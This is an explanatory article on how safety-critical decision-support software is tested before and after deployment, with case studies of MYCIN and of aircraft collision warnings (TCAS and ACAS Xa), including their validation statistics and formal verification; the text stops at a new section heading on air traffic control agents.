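# Testing safety-critical AI decision support before deployment, from internal checks to field validation

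## The stages of testing and what each can show

Safety-critical decision support is software that advises a person when lives may be at stake but leaves the decision to that person. Examples include a cockpit collision warning with an instruction to climb, a hospital alert that a patient may be developing sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), and a second opinion on a doctor's diagnosis. Some systems apply rules written by experts, some apply statistical patterns from past cases, and the newest run on large language models. Developers, hospitals and regulators test them in stages, from desk checks without users to measurements of what happened to real people.

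Decision support is hard to test because a person decides whether to follow the advice. Accuracy is how often the software gives the right answer. Its effect depends on what people decide with the advice, compared with what they would have decided without it, and an accurate system can still make decisions worse. Suppose doctors working alone get 90 cases out of 100 right, and a program gets 95 right, including all 10 that the doctors miss. If the doctors accept only 3 of those 10 corrections, and switch to the program's answer in the 5 cases where it is wrong, they finish with 88. Comparing the doctors with the program alone would show that the program is more accurate, but not that using it makes the doctors less accurate. Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, therefore want trials to compare decision makers who have the tool with decision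 makers who don't.

Testers also have to choose what to measure. A process measure records how well someone did the work, such as experts' rating of a treatment plan. An outcome measure records what eventually happened, such as recovery, death or a collision. The early stages rely on process measures because testers can collect many of them quickly. It is often reasonable to hope that better decisions will lead to better outcomes, but Park and colleagues treat a gain on an intermediate measure as a reason to fund a large trial, never as a substitute for one.

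### From the desk to the ward

Testing usually starts with cheap, artificial checks and moves to expensive trials under real conditions. The stages, in order, are an internal coherence check, a scenario test, external validation on past data, a silent trial, early live use, field validation, and monitoring for as long as the system stays in service. Real projects skip stages and return to earlier ones.

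An **internal coherence check** tests whether a system, or the argument for its safety, is complete and free of contradiction, without using new evidence from the world. An early example was built for ONCOCIN, a program that used if-then rules, many of them about drug doses, to advise doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on patients in trials of experimental treatments. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System* (Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe, 1982) describes a second program that checked those rules. It gathered all the rules that set the same quantity in the same context, listed every combination of the conditions they mentioned, and worked out which rules applied to each combination. It reported a conflict when two rules gave different answers for the same combination, a redundancy when they gave the same answer, "subsumption" when one rule merely repeated another with an extra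 condition, and a gap when no rule applied.

For one drug, the dose depended on whether the patient's blood counts required a reduction, whether this was the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it was the first cycle after significant radiation, which makes eight combinations. The checker found one conflict, one redundancy and two gaps. During ONCOCIN's development, the checker also found rules that the cancer specialist had forgotten.

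This check takes few resources, since it needs no patients and can run before the rest of the software works. An expert still has to review the results, because a purely logical search also reports missing rules for impossible cases, such as pregnant men. The check doesn't show whether the advice is good. Every rule in the table could give the wrong dose and the table would still pass. A system that learned from data has no such rules to tabulate, so the check applies mainly to its specification and its safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case can pass the check and still be wrong, because a consistent argument can rest on false premises.

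A **scenario test** is a trial on constructed, simulated or replayed cases, with or without human users. The early landmark is MYCIN, a Stanford program that asked a doctor questions about a patient with a serious infection and recommended antibiotics. Its builders twice asked specialists to grade its advice, and both times the specialists approved of about 75% of it, but nobody knew whether that was a good score. The graders also knew they were judging a computer and seemed to grade it more harshly as a result.

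Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979), in *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, dealt with both problems. For each of ten difficult meningitis cases, they assembled ten prescriptions: MYCIN's, those of five Stanford infectious-disease faculty, a fellow, a resident and a medical student, and the treatment the patient actually received. They sent these, uniformly formatted and in random order, to eight specialists at other institutions, who did not know that one of the prescribers was a machine. The specialists rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for the faculty and 30% for the student. The best faculty member received only two fewer acceptable ratings than MYCIN out of eighty, so the results support at most the claim that MYCIN was about as good as the Stanford specialists.

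This was purely a process measure. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter of the 1984 book on the project by MYCIN's builders, explains that they did not judge the system by patients' recovery because people with severe infections sometimes die on the best available treatment and sometimes get better on the wrong drug. They tested whether MYCIN agreed with the specialists instead, so an answer that matched theirs passed even if later events proved everyone wrong. That choice is defensible, but the experts were an inconsistent standard. By the builders' own calculation, two of them picked at random would disagree four times in ten about whether a given treatment was acceptable.

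The main burden of such a test is the time it takes people to judge the answers. In the second MYCIN study, some graders took more than a year to return their forms, and the blinded study was limited to ten cases because each grader had a hundred prescriptions to rate. The test also did not include a doctor deciding at the bedside whether to believe MYCIN. The program worked from detailed case summaries that a careful reader had compiled from the charts.

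**External validation** measures a model's accuracy on data from a place or period that the developers did not use. A model can learn patterns specific to one hospital, such as which tests its doctors order or how its clerks code a diagnosis, and lose much of its accuracy at another. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that the model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a sepsis model has an AUC of 0.8, a patient who developed sepsis gets a higher score than a patient who did not in four out of five such pairs.

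AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients. It does not measure how many alerts a ward would get in a night, which depends on the alarm threshold and how rare the condition is, or whether an alert would have come before the doctors noticed the problem. This stage takes little work when good records exist, and most of the effort goes into obtaining the records and finding the problems in them.

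In a **silent trial**, also called a shadow trial, the system runs on live data at the place of use while the operator hides its output from the people who make the decisions. A model can perform better on archived data than on live data, because somebody may have filled in late laboratory results and corrected mistyped ones before researchers received the archive. A silent trial tests the model on data as it arrives, including any gaps and errors. Testers learn whether the data feed works, how many alerts the system would have sent and how many would have been right. They don't learn how staff would have responded, because staff never see the alerts. The trial requires a working connection to the live system and enough time for outcomes to come in. A hospital should also decide beforehand what to do if the hidden output suggests that a patient is in danger.

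**Early live use** is small-scale, closely watched use in which the advice reaches real users. It is the first stage at which testers can see whether people under normal pressure read the advice, understand it and act on it, and the first at which bad advice can hurt someone. There are too few cases to measure deaths or rare accidents, and the users are seldom typical. Edward Shortliffe (2023), in *Role of evaluation throughout the life cycle of biomedical and health AI*, notes that the clinicians who helped to build a system usually become its first adopters. They are likely to be more forgiving than later users.

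**Field validation** measures the system's effect on decisions and outcomes in real use, against a comparison. The strongest design is a randomized trial, in which chance decides who gets the advice. If patients are randomized individually, a doctor can apply what they learned from the advice on one patient to another who was supposed to go without it. Park and colleagues list ways to avoid this problem. A cluster trial randomizes whole groups of users or whole facilities. A stepped-wedge trial introduces the tool to every site in stages, so that the sites still waiting serve as the comparison. Comparing the months before and after introduction is cheaper, but it mixes the tool's effect with other changes over that period, such as those in staff, treatments and prices. Shortliffe, who has worked in the field since the 1970s, calls controlled trials of decision support in busy wards "devilishly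 complex". The result of any field validation is specific to the software version, users and sites studied.

**Monitoring** comes next and costs money for as long as the system is in service. Patients and software change, and a hospital may start using a tool on people it wasn't designed for. Monitoring can catch a drop in accuracy or a cluster of accidents, but it is less able to show the cause, since there is usually no comparison group left. Correct alerts also make the data harder to interpret. If a doctor acts on one and the patient never develops sepsis, the record looks the same as it would after a false alarm.

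### Why the stages come in this order

MYCIN never formally got past scenario tests. Its builders planned to try it on hospital wards but never did, as they report in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of the same book. They retired its infectious disease knowledge base in 1978. A consultation required typing answers to 50 or 60 questions, some about data already stored on other computers in the same building. The program ran only on machines that hospital wards did not have. The doctors closest to the project worked at a teaching hospital and may not have needed or wanted help with antibiotics. A later workshop report, *Artificial Intelligence Based Approaches to Identify Molecular Determinants of Exceptional Health*, adds legal concerns to these obstacles and gives the data entry time as 30 minutes.

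The blinded study could not have revealed any of this, whatever MYCIN's score. The builders had expected a documented need and a high-performing program to be enough, which they now call naive. They concluded, "Acceptability is different from high performance."

Their book also lists nine steps for bringing an expert system into use, which go back to a 1975 discussion. The steps are design, a first prototype, informal test cases, a structured evaluation of performance, a separate evaluation of whether users accept the system, extended field testing in one setting, follow-up studies in a large community of users, changes for wider distribution, and general release with firm plans for upkeep. When they wrote, only a few expert systems had reached the performance evaluation, and essentially none had reached the acceptance evaluation.

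*The Problem of Evaluation* argues for this sequence because each study can take the results of the earlier ones for granted. Testing in order saves money and makes failures easier to diagnose. If specialists have approved the advice and users still reject the program, the fault must lie elsewhere, in the wording, the keyboard or the time it takes. Shortliffe applies the same logic to a later stage, writing that if clinicians never change a decision because of the system, "there is no point in asking whether patients have benefited".

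A later study can take an earlier result for granted only if the result still holds in the new setting. MYCIN scored 65% on thorough written summaries of ten meningitis cases. If a tired resident leaves out a finding, the program could give a poor recommendation despite that score, so bad advice could still explain a poor result in the later study. Passing one stage is therefore a reason to begin the next, but a rather weak predictor of how it will go.

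MYCIN's builders also had difficulty deciding what counts as a pass. They had wanted a majority of experts to approve its advice in at least 90% of cases before any clinical use. This requirement was a gate, a condition set in advance that a system must meet before the next stage starts. The blinded study later revealed a problem with it, but only because the study also evaluated Stanford faculty members. None of them won majority approval in more than five of the ten cases, while MYCIN won it in seven. A gate that the best available humans would fail keeps out good systems along with bad ones.

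Shortliffe warns that financial and time pressures may also lead commercial developers to skip steps such as formal usability testing, and that skipping them can seriously damage a tool's eventual impact.

### The comparison with drug trials

People often propose the phases of a drug trial as a template for testing AI. Park and colleagues published a table comparing the two. All of them worked for IBM, which sold medical AI at the time. The last column of the table below adds the nearest stage from the sequence above.

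| Phase | Drug | AI in healthcare | Nearest stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Develop the compound; laboratory and animal tests | Study users' needs, check data quality, build the algorithm, measure its accuracy on limited data | Internal coherence check; first accuracy tests |
| 1 | Find the best dose and the toxic effects | Set the alarm threshold; run usability tests on scenarios | Scenario test; external validation |
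| 2 | Early tests of efficacy; look for side effects | Intended users try the system; pilot study in a clinical setting | Scenario test with users; early live use |
| 3 | Clinical trial | Clinical trial | Field validation |
| 4 | Surveillance after marketing | Surveillance for drift in performance | Monitoring |

Some of the parallels are good. An alarm threshold is like a dose, because staff get too many false alarms if it is set too low and the system misses patients if it is set too high. Phase 3 means much the same thing in both columns.

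The silent trial has no row of its own, and drug testing could hardly have an equivalent. Software can produce its full output for a real patient without affecting that patient's care, whereas a drug has to be taken to have any effect. Testers of decision support can therefore observe it under live conditions at low cost and with almost no risk of harm, which drug developers cannot do.

In other respects, drugs are easier to test. A pill acts on the body whatever the doctor thinks of it, but advice has an effect only through someone who has to notice it, understand it and trust it enough to follow good advice without also following bad advice. A drug also stays the same from one phase to the next, while software changes. Park and colleagues concede that a change in a system that keeps learning may mean going back through several phases at once. They also prefer that developers not evaluate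 their own tools, especially in the later phases.

### What a run without failures proves

Early testing often ends with a sentence of the same form: the testers ran so many cases and saw no dangerous failure. A simple rule gives the weight of such a sentence. Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n clean trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now look for the failure rate at which so long a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

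(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure with more than 95% probability. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) offered this rule, for series of more than 30 patients, to surgeons reporting complication rates of zero.

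After 300 scenarios without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A system that gives dangerous advice to one patient in a hundred would still pass such a test about one time in twenty. At a hospital that uses it on 10,000 patients a year, it would make about 100 dangerous recommendations annually. A single failure among the 300 scenarios raises the limit to about 1.6%. MYCIN's blinded study had too few cases for the 3/n shortcut, but the exact formula can be used instead. The program covered the treatable microbes in all ten cases, and that result alone is compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%.

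The limit is an upper bound on the true rate, not an estimate of it. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it can make an unseen side effect look more common than it is. After 300 scenarios without a failure, the true rate may be one in a million, but the test cannot distinguish that from one in two hundred.

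The same arithmetic makes it infeasible to demonstrate reliability by testing for the most dangerous uses. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, puts the traditional requirement for life-critical systems at a failure probability between one in ten million and one in a billion, for missions of one to ten hours. For a target near the lenient end, one failure in ten million hours, inverting the rule gives n = 3 × 10⁷, or 30 million hours of operation without a failure. That would take about 3,400 years with one copy of the system, or 34 years with a hundred copies running in parallel. Strictly speaking, the count would have to restart after every change to the software.

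Butler and Finelli looked for ways to shorten the testing. One was to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. They tried this on data from six programs, with a target of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions, and found that the last bug that needed fixing would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to appear, depending on the program. They found one exception, where a system receives an input only once a day and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, which shortens the test for the same target to about 16 months.

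Some decision support can be tested much faster than it is used. A doctor might consult an antibiotic adviser a few times a day, and a computer could run through years of consultations overnight. But somebody still has to judge whether each answer was right, as Butler and Finelli point out, and MYCIN's graders needed months for a handful of cases. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) make a related point about simulation. Fast, cheap computers have made enormous test runs feasible, and the doubt is now about the test set-up: whether the simulated inputs reach the software as real ones would, and whether the program that marks the answers can be trusted.

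The rule also requires the test cases to be a random sample from the same population as the cases in real use. Three hundred scenarios invented by a team don't meet this condition, and the scenarios nobody thought of are the most likely to cause trouble. If the software was tested alone, 3/n bounds only the software's failure rate, and the failure rate of a nurse or pilot using it is still unknown.

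Littlewood and Strigini see three honest options for such systems: keep them out of use, put them into use with limited confidence that they meet their targets, or set less demanding targets for their first years. They regard the last option as a social and political decision about acceptable risk, and they would rather people made it openly than claimed more than the technical evidence can prove.

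## Aircraft collision warnings, from simulated encounters to service

Airliners carry a collision warning system as their last protection against hitting another aircraft, after route planning and air traffic control. It tracks nearby traffic and, in the final minute before a possible collision, issues a "resolution advisory", such as "climb" or "do not descend", for the pilot to carry out. Today's system is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). Its successor is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), and the version for airliners is ACAS Xa.

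Katz, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trace the American requirement for aircraft to carry a collision avoidance system to two collisions in California, over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos in 1986. The system, TCAS, follows hand-written rules. It extends the paths of both aircraft in straight lines and checks how soon and how closely they would pass. If they would pass too close, it projects a standard climb and a standard descent, allows five seconds for the pilot to react, and picks the direction that gives more vertical separation. It then issues the mildest advisory in that direction that gives enough separation.

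Many other rules deal with poor sensor data and awkward geometry. These rules interact, so a small change to one can have effects that are hard to predict. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that the latest version, 7.1, contained only a few changes but took nearly six years to develop and validate. TCAS also gives many unnecessary alerts. In American recordings, more than 80% of its alerts came during normal operations, often when two aircraft were legitimately passing 500 feet apart vertically.

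### Working out the advice in advance

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on a replacement, ACAS X, in 2009. Its designers specify how aircraft are likely to move and how bad each possible event would be, and a computer works out the advice from this information rather than from hand-written rules for when to climb.

Mathematically this is a Markov decision process: a choice repeated at short intervals, in which the chance of each next situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken. The situation includes the distance between the aircraft, their vertical speeds, their difference in altitude and any advisory already in force. The probabilities allow for an intruder (the other aircraft) that changes course and for a pilot who responds late or weakly. For every situation s and every action a, including silence, the computer calculates the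 expected total cost:

Q(s, a) = C(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × min Q(s′, a′)

C is the immediate cost of the action. P is the chance that situation s′ follows, the sum covers every possible s′, and the minimum is the cost of the best action available in s′. Dynamic programming solves the equation by working backwards from the end of the encounter, where the costs are known.

Suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 points and an alert carries a penalty of 10. If staying silent for one more second, and acting as well as possible afterwards, leaves a 2% chance of a near-collision, the expected penalty for silence is 20. If an alert now would cut that chance to 0.2%, its expected penalty is 10 + 2 = 12, so the system should alert. If the two chances are instead 0.8% and 0.1%, the expected penalty is 8 for silence and 11 for an alert, so the system should wait. Raising the penalty for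 an alert to 20 would make silence the better choice in the first case too, at 20 against 22, even though the two aircraft are in the same situation.

The computer stores the costs in a large table before takeoff. In flight, the tracking software produces a set of possible positions and speeds, each weighted by its likelihood. Once a second, the system looks up the costs for these, interpolates between the table's entries, and adds corrections for factors the table leaves out, such as the ground below or the other aircraft's advisory. It then advises the action with the lowest cost.

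Human judgment therefore enters ACAS X mainly through the penalties set for outcomes such as alerts. Holland and colleagues describe adjusting these penalties in nine rounds over fifteen months. The first three versions gave fewer alerts than TCAS overall but more of the disruptive kind, which make a pilot climb or descend. The team raised the general penalty for an alert and added another that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one. By the ninth round, disruptive alerts were 28% less frequent than with TCAS. To pass each round, ACAS X had to match or beat TCAS on every measure, which is stricter than having to be better on balance.

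### Proving parts of the table safe

A lookup table can be checked for internal coherence, much as ONCOCIN's dosing rules were, and geometry also provides a standard for judging whether its advisories are correct. Engineers count a near mid-air collision, or near-collision for short, whenever two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. An advisory is unsafe if a pilot who obeys it can end up in a near-collision.

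Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, checked a development version of the table as part of the FAA's programme. They imagined a flat disc of near-collision size sliding along the path of an aircraft whose pilot obeys an advisory as gently as the standards allow. The advisory's safe region is wherever the disc can never touch the intruder. Using software that checks each step of a proof, they then proved that a pilot who obeys an advisory from inside its safe region will not have a near-collision, however the pilot varies the manoeuvre within the advisory's limits.

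The third step was to compare these regions with the advice in the table. The team checked all of the grid's roughly 648.6 billion points, which combine 698,819 sets of horizontal positions and speeds with 928,125 sets of vertical positions, vertical speeds and advisory status. With a pilot delay of three seconds, at 97.7% of the points either the table's advice was safe or no advisory could be proved safe. At the other 2.3%, some 15 billion points, the table gave advice that could lead to a near-collision when a provably safe alternative existed.

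In one of these counterexamples, an aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet a minute. An intruder 1,200 feet above it and 4,000 feet away is descending at the same rate, and the distance between them is shrinking by 180 feet a second. Without an advisory, they would swap altitudes and then pass about 1,000 feet apart. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeyed would level off in the intruder's path, and about 20 seconds later the aircraft would be within 67 feet of each other vertically. The cause was a poor estimate of the time until the aircraft would meet, which the developers started to correct.

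The 2.3% is a share of grid points, many of which describe situations that hardly ever occur, so it does not measure how often ACAS X gives bad advice in flight. The proof also assumed that each advisory would stay in force indefinitely, whereas in many of the counterexamples ACAS X would have corrected itself a few seconds later. Other assumptions made the check too lenient. It assumed perfect sensors and an intruder flying in a straight line, and it did not cover the corrections the system adds in flight or the interpolated advice between grid points.

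Later work relaxed the straight-line assumption. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) model the encounter as a game in which the intruder may turn, climb or descend, and prove from which starting positions the other pilot can still avoid a collision. They have to limit how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, since no strategy can escape a sufficiently agile aircraft. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) shows how to carry over the original safety proof when engineers rewrite the formula for a safe region in a more usable form.

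Jeannin and colleagues also sorted their counterexamples into stress tests for simulation. An automatic search of this kind is good at finding failures that random sampling would take years to find. Testers still need a model of real traffic to estimate how often those failures would happen, because the search doesn't measure frequency.

### Encounter models and the risk ratio

The standard safety measure is the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. For example, a simulator might run a million encounters, of which 10,000 end in a near-collision when neither aircraft has a warning system. With the system, 350 of those still do, and its advice causes near-collisions in another 50 encounters where the aircraft would otherwise have missed each other. The risk ratio is (350 + 50) / 10,000, or 4%. Engineers call the 350 "unresolved"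 and the 50 "induced". They examine the induced ones most closely because the passengers would have been safer without the system.

The risk ratio does not measure how many dangerous encounters occur. If traffic growth doubles them, a system with a 4% risk ratio will leave twice as many near-collisions.

The simulated encounters have to resemble real ones. EUROCONTROL's *European Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS) Xa Change Proposal (CP)1 validation report* (2022) describes how the organization, which coordinates air traffic management across Europe, built its encounters from radar data. It collected over 12 million flight hours of data from nine countries, nearly all from 2015 and 2016, and found about 1.6 million close encounters. Some of the aircraft had been following TCAS advisories at the time. Where a recorded message showed this, the team removed the advisory's effect so that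 the "without" case would not include avoidance by TCAS.

Very few of the real encounters came near a collision, so the team kept the 22,876 in which the aircraft had passed within half a nautical mile horizontally and might have triggered an advisory. They reasoned that, at that distance, only luck had kept the aircraft from passing directly over one another. The team counted how often each combination of speeds, altitudes and manoeuvres occurred, drew new encounters at random from those counts, and set the horizontal miss distance below 500 feet. Only vertical separation, which the advisories change, could then prevent a near-collision.

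The simulations covered nine million generated encounters, each run with ACAS Xa and again with TCAS version 7.1, and took about three months on rented cloud computers. At about 70 seconds each, the encounters total some 175,000 hours. EUROCONTROL describes the set as equivalent to about thirty billion flight hours, which is an estimate of how much ordinary flying it would take to produce that many close encounters. That estimate is only as accurate as the encounter model.

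| Measure in the European validation | TCAS 7.1 | ACAS Xa |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio, all airspace, pilots obey | about 4.9% | 3.7–4.2% |
| Advisories issued in replayed radar encounters | 1,624 | 638 |
| Very close radar encounters without a corrective advisory, out of 86 | 2 | 13 |
| Encounters with unequipped aircraft in which the preliminary "traffic" alert came less than 5 seconds before the advisory, or not at all | 71 | 104 |

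Without any warning system, the sample contained 3,835 near-collisions. The risk ratios imply that about 188 would remain with TCAS and between 142 and 161 with ACAS Xa. The figure is 142 when the intruder broadcasts its satellite-derived position through a system called ADS-B. When both aircraft have a warning system and both pilots obey it, about 4 of 2,280 near-collisions would remain with either TCAS or ACAS Xa.

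EUROCONTROL's testers looked for ways ACAS Xa was worse than TCAS. They found one between about 5,000 and 13,500 feet, when both aircraft carried a warning system. When the aircraft were both climbing or both descending, ACAS Xa sometimes instructed pilots to level off after crossing the other aircraft's altitude, which caused near-collisions that TCAS would have avoided. The effect was so small that the testers had to simulate about fifty times as many near-collisions in that altitude band to study it. They judged it an order of magnitude smaller than ACAS Xa's overall benefit.

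ACAS Xa also failed a European criterion from 2015, classed as a "showstopper", that required a corrective advisory in at least 95% of very close encounters. It issued one in 73 of 86, or 85%. Two international working groups discussed the result and accepted it in exchange for fewer alerts and a lower collision risk. EUROCONTROL added that the criteria dated from the design phase and should serve only as a guide. The decision is reasonable, since the aircraft closed very slowly in all the missed encounters and the simulations found no added danger. But the groups relaxed the condition after seeing the result, and the evidence that this was harmless came from the same simulations that the radar replay was meant to supplement.

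An American evaluation nine years earlier had been far more favourable to ACAS X. Using encounters based on nine months of US radar data, Holland and colleagues found a risk ratio of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for ACAS X, a 59% improvement, compared with 16–24% in Europe. Both the software and the airspace differed, so the gap has no single explanation. Anyone quoting a risk ratio should therefore state which software version and encounter model produced it.

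### Why nobody can measure the collision rate by flying

Mid-air collisions between airliners are now too rare to be used to test a new warning system. Katz and colleagues put the rate at about one per 650 million flight hours for jet transports, which together fly a little over 75 million hours a year, so there is roughly one collision every nine years worldwide. By the 3/n rule, showing with 95% confidence that a new system is no worse than this would take 1.95 billion hours without a collision, or 26 years with every jet transport in the world using the system. Distinguishing a 20% improvement from chance would take centuries, and the collision rate would still reflect controllers and route planning as much as the warning system.

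So the case for ACAS Xa depends on the encounter model, which itself has to be validated against recorded traffic. EUROCONTROL checked that the generated encounters looked realistic to operational experts, that their statistics resembled the radar data, and that the risk figures were similar to those from an older European model. Two outside organisations, the French company Egis Avia and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, examined samples with their own simulators. The simulated UK airspace in which researchers test air traffic control agents needs the same kind of validation.

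Agreement with the older model is weak support, because EUROCONTROL concedes that the older model did not adequately cover the type of encounter that led to the 2002 collision over Überlingen. A better check is to compare how the same software performs on recorded and invented encounters. This check gave mixed results for a second set of invented encounters, meant to represent day-to-day traffic. ACAS Xa reduced advisories at large horizontal distances by 60% in the radar recordings and 63% in the model. It reduced advisories overall by 60% in the recordings but only 45% in the model. The model's results were in the right direction, but its estimate of an effect's size can be off by a quarter. Near-collisions cannot be compared this way because the recordings contain too few.

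The model also extrapolates from 12 million hours to 30 billion, 2,500 times as many. Sampling can recombine the speeds and turns that radar recorded, but it can't produce behaviour absent from the recordings. There were too few conflicts between three aircraft to model, so EUROCONTROL relied on American tests for those. Traffic also changes over time. Controllers at Maastricht, who handle the upper airspace over the Low Countries and part of Germany, reported that aircraft now fly higher than a decade ago, descend at more varied speeds and follow fewer fixed routes.

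Sensors are a separate weakness. EUROCONTROL points out that testers tried the advice on encounters equivalent to billions of flight hours, while the tracking software had only tens of thousands of hours of data, much of it from flight trials. Two recent tracking faults in TCAS equipment got through careful validation, and finding and fixing them took more than a year. This is the best argument for flight tests, even though the programme can't learn its collision rate from them, because a real aircraft has real antennas, radio interference and wiring. The fifteen months of tuning prepared ACAS X for its first proof-of-concept flight test, scheduled for August 2013.

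### Pilots who do something else

The European risk ratios assume a standard pilot, as defined by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO). This pilot waits five seconds after the first advisory, then accelerates at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute. After later advisories, the pilot waits two and a half seconds.

Real pilots vary more than the standard assumes. EUROCONTROL notes that flight monitoring has found responses that are too slow or too aggressive, and manufacturers now offer a function that lets the autopilot fly the advisory. ACAS Xu, a version of ACAS X for drones, gives advice to turn as well as to climb or descend. Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, in *Remote pilot modelling for evaluation of ACAS Xu*, report results from an earlier simulator study in which remote pilots used a prototype. The pilots obeyed 94% of vertical advisories, both first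 and later ones, and 94% of first advisories to turn. But the system kept revising its turn advisories, and from the fourth update on, compliance was below 50%, which the study attributed to the number of updates. Response times averaged 2.8 seconds, faster than the standard assumes, but ranged from under one second to more than ten.

The participants were remote pilots using an early version in a simulator, so their compliance rate doesn't carry over to an airline cockpit, where ACAS Xa gives no advice to turn. The result still matters because each update may have been the best advice at that moment by the system's own calculation, yet people would not follow the whole series. A simulation with the standard pilot model would not have shown this.

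Compliance also matters more than small improvements in the software. Suppose an aircraft with a warning system meets one without, and the system reduces the risk to 4.9% of what it would be without the system if the pilot obeys, but has no effect if the pilot ignores it. If one pilot in ten ignores it, the overall risk ratio is 0.9 × 4.9% + 0.1 × 100%, or 14.4%. Better software with a ratio of 4% would lower the overall ratio to 13.6%. Keeping the old software but persuading half of the non-compliant pilots to obey would lower it to 9.7%. These compliance rates are invented, but the conclusion holds for any realistic rates.

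Reducing unnecessary alerts is therefore partly a safety measure, if pilots who hear fewer false alarms trust the real ones more. EUROCONTROL makes this plausible argument, but its simulations could not test it because false alarms don't make the simulated pilots less responsive. The simulations did test whether the advice still works when one of two pilots ignores it. In those runs, ACAS Xa left up to 47% less risk than TCAS, a larger reduction than when both pilots follow the advice.

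### Überlingen

On 1 July 2002 a Russian airliner and a cargo jet collided over Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. Both aircraft had a working collision avoidance system (TCAS). The controller noticed late that they were converging at the same altitude and told the Russian crew to descend. Moments later the airliner's TCAS issued an advisory to climb, and the cargo jet's issued one to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the cargo crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. The controller's screen did not show the advisories.

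Either instruction would have worked if everyone had followed the same source. The two TCAS units had coordinated as designed, but the controller was not part of that coordination, and the rules at the time did not make clear enough whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller. ICAO later stated explicitly that pilots must follow a resolution advisory even when it contradicts the controller.

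The accident also drew attention to a fault in the software. Once one aircraft has moved against its advisory, the best response is to reverse the other aircraft's advisory. A timely instruction to climb could have allowed the cargo jet to avoid the collision. TCAS version 7.0 often failed to reverse advisories when both aircraft were descending, as in this accident, or both were climbing. A near-collision over Yaizu, Japan, had involved the same kind of conflict the year before. EUROCONTROL reports that the fault's expected rate exceeded the rate Europe tolerates for catastrophic events caused by equipment. Version 7.1 monitors whether the pilot is complying and reverses the advisory in time. A 2011 European regulation made this version compulsory, nine years after the accident.

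EUROCONTROL also built a separate encounter model that generates only these vertical chases, because a representative sample contains too few of them to assess. In 100,000 such encounters where both aircraft carried the same system and one pilot did not respond, version 7.1 was clearly safer than 7.0, and ACAS Xa was safer still. In American simulations, ACAS Xa had a more than threefold advantage over 7.1. European law now requires an effective response in this situation, so the accident, which earlier tests had not anticipated, is now a standard test case.

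Other accidents have exposed gaps that better advice could not close. In 2006 an airliner and a business jet collided head-on over Brazil. Maggard (2023) says in *Collision Avoidance Systems*, a presentation for the FAA, that the business jet's pilots did not realise their transponder and TCAS were off, so neither crew received any warning. The FAA later tightened its requirements for alerting crews when the system stops working, and it now classes a missing advisory as a hazardous failure.

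### Approval, and service in 2026

The FAA's equipment standard for ACAS Xa took effect in February 2020, and in March 2022 the agency stopped accepting applications for new TCAS designs. By September 2023, according to Maggard, no manufacturer had received a certification for ACAS Xa or even applied for one. Europe did not yet allow it.

EUROCONTROL recommended in 2022 that Europe accept ACAS Xa and monitor it in service. EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, then drafted a rule change with the FAA and EUROCONTROL's experts. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal of the European Union (2025) on 18 February 2025 and came into force twenty days later. It lets large aeroplanes carry either TCAS version 7.1 or ACAS Xa. Airlines do not have to switch, as FlightGlobal reported when EASA published its proposal. In the United States, both systems satisfy the operating rules, but a bill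 summarised by the House Transportation Committee (2026) would require aircraft that must now carry TCAS to upgrade to ACAS Xa.

It is unclear how many airliners have switched to ACAS Xa. A trade press article from May 2026, Bianco's *ACAS X Is Already in the Cockpit*, describes it as already replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. Ten months earlier, MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Can AI replace air traffic controllers* (2025) described ACAS X as "being tested". Even if adoption has been quick, the new system can't yet have a meaningful collision record of its own.

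On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport at roughly 300 feet. Warning systems withhold resolution advisories that close to the ground, where an instruction to descend could be fatal. The encounters in the European validation started at 1,000 feet. In response to the collision, a team from the body that writes the American equipment standards has been studying changes to ACAS Xa's low-altitude alerts, and NASA's *Low Altitude RA Virtual Pilot Tabletop* collected pilots' opinions on them. Any change will need new simulations, with an encounter model that includes helicopters and airliners at such low heights.

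## Air traffic control agents and the trainee controllers' exam

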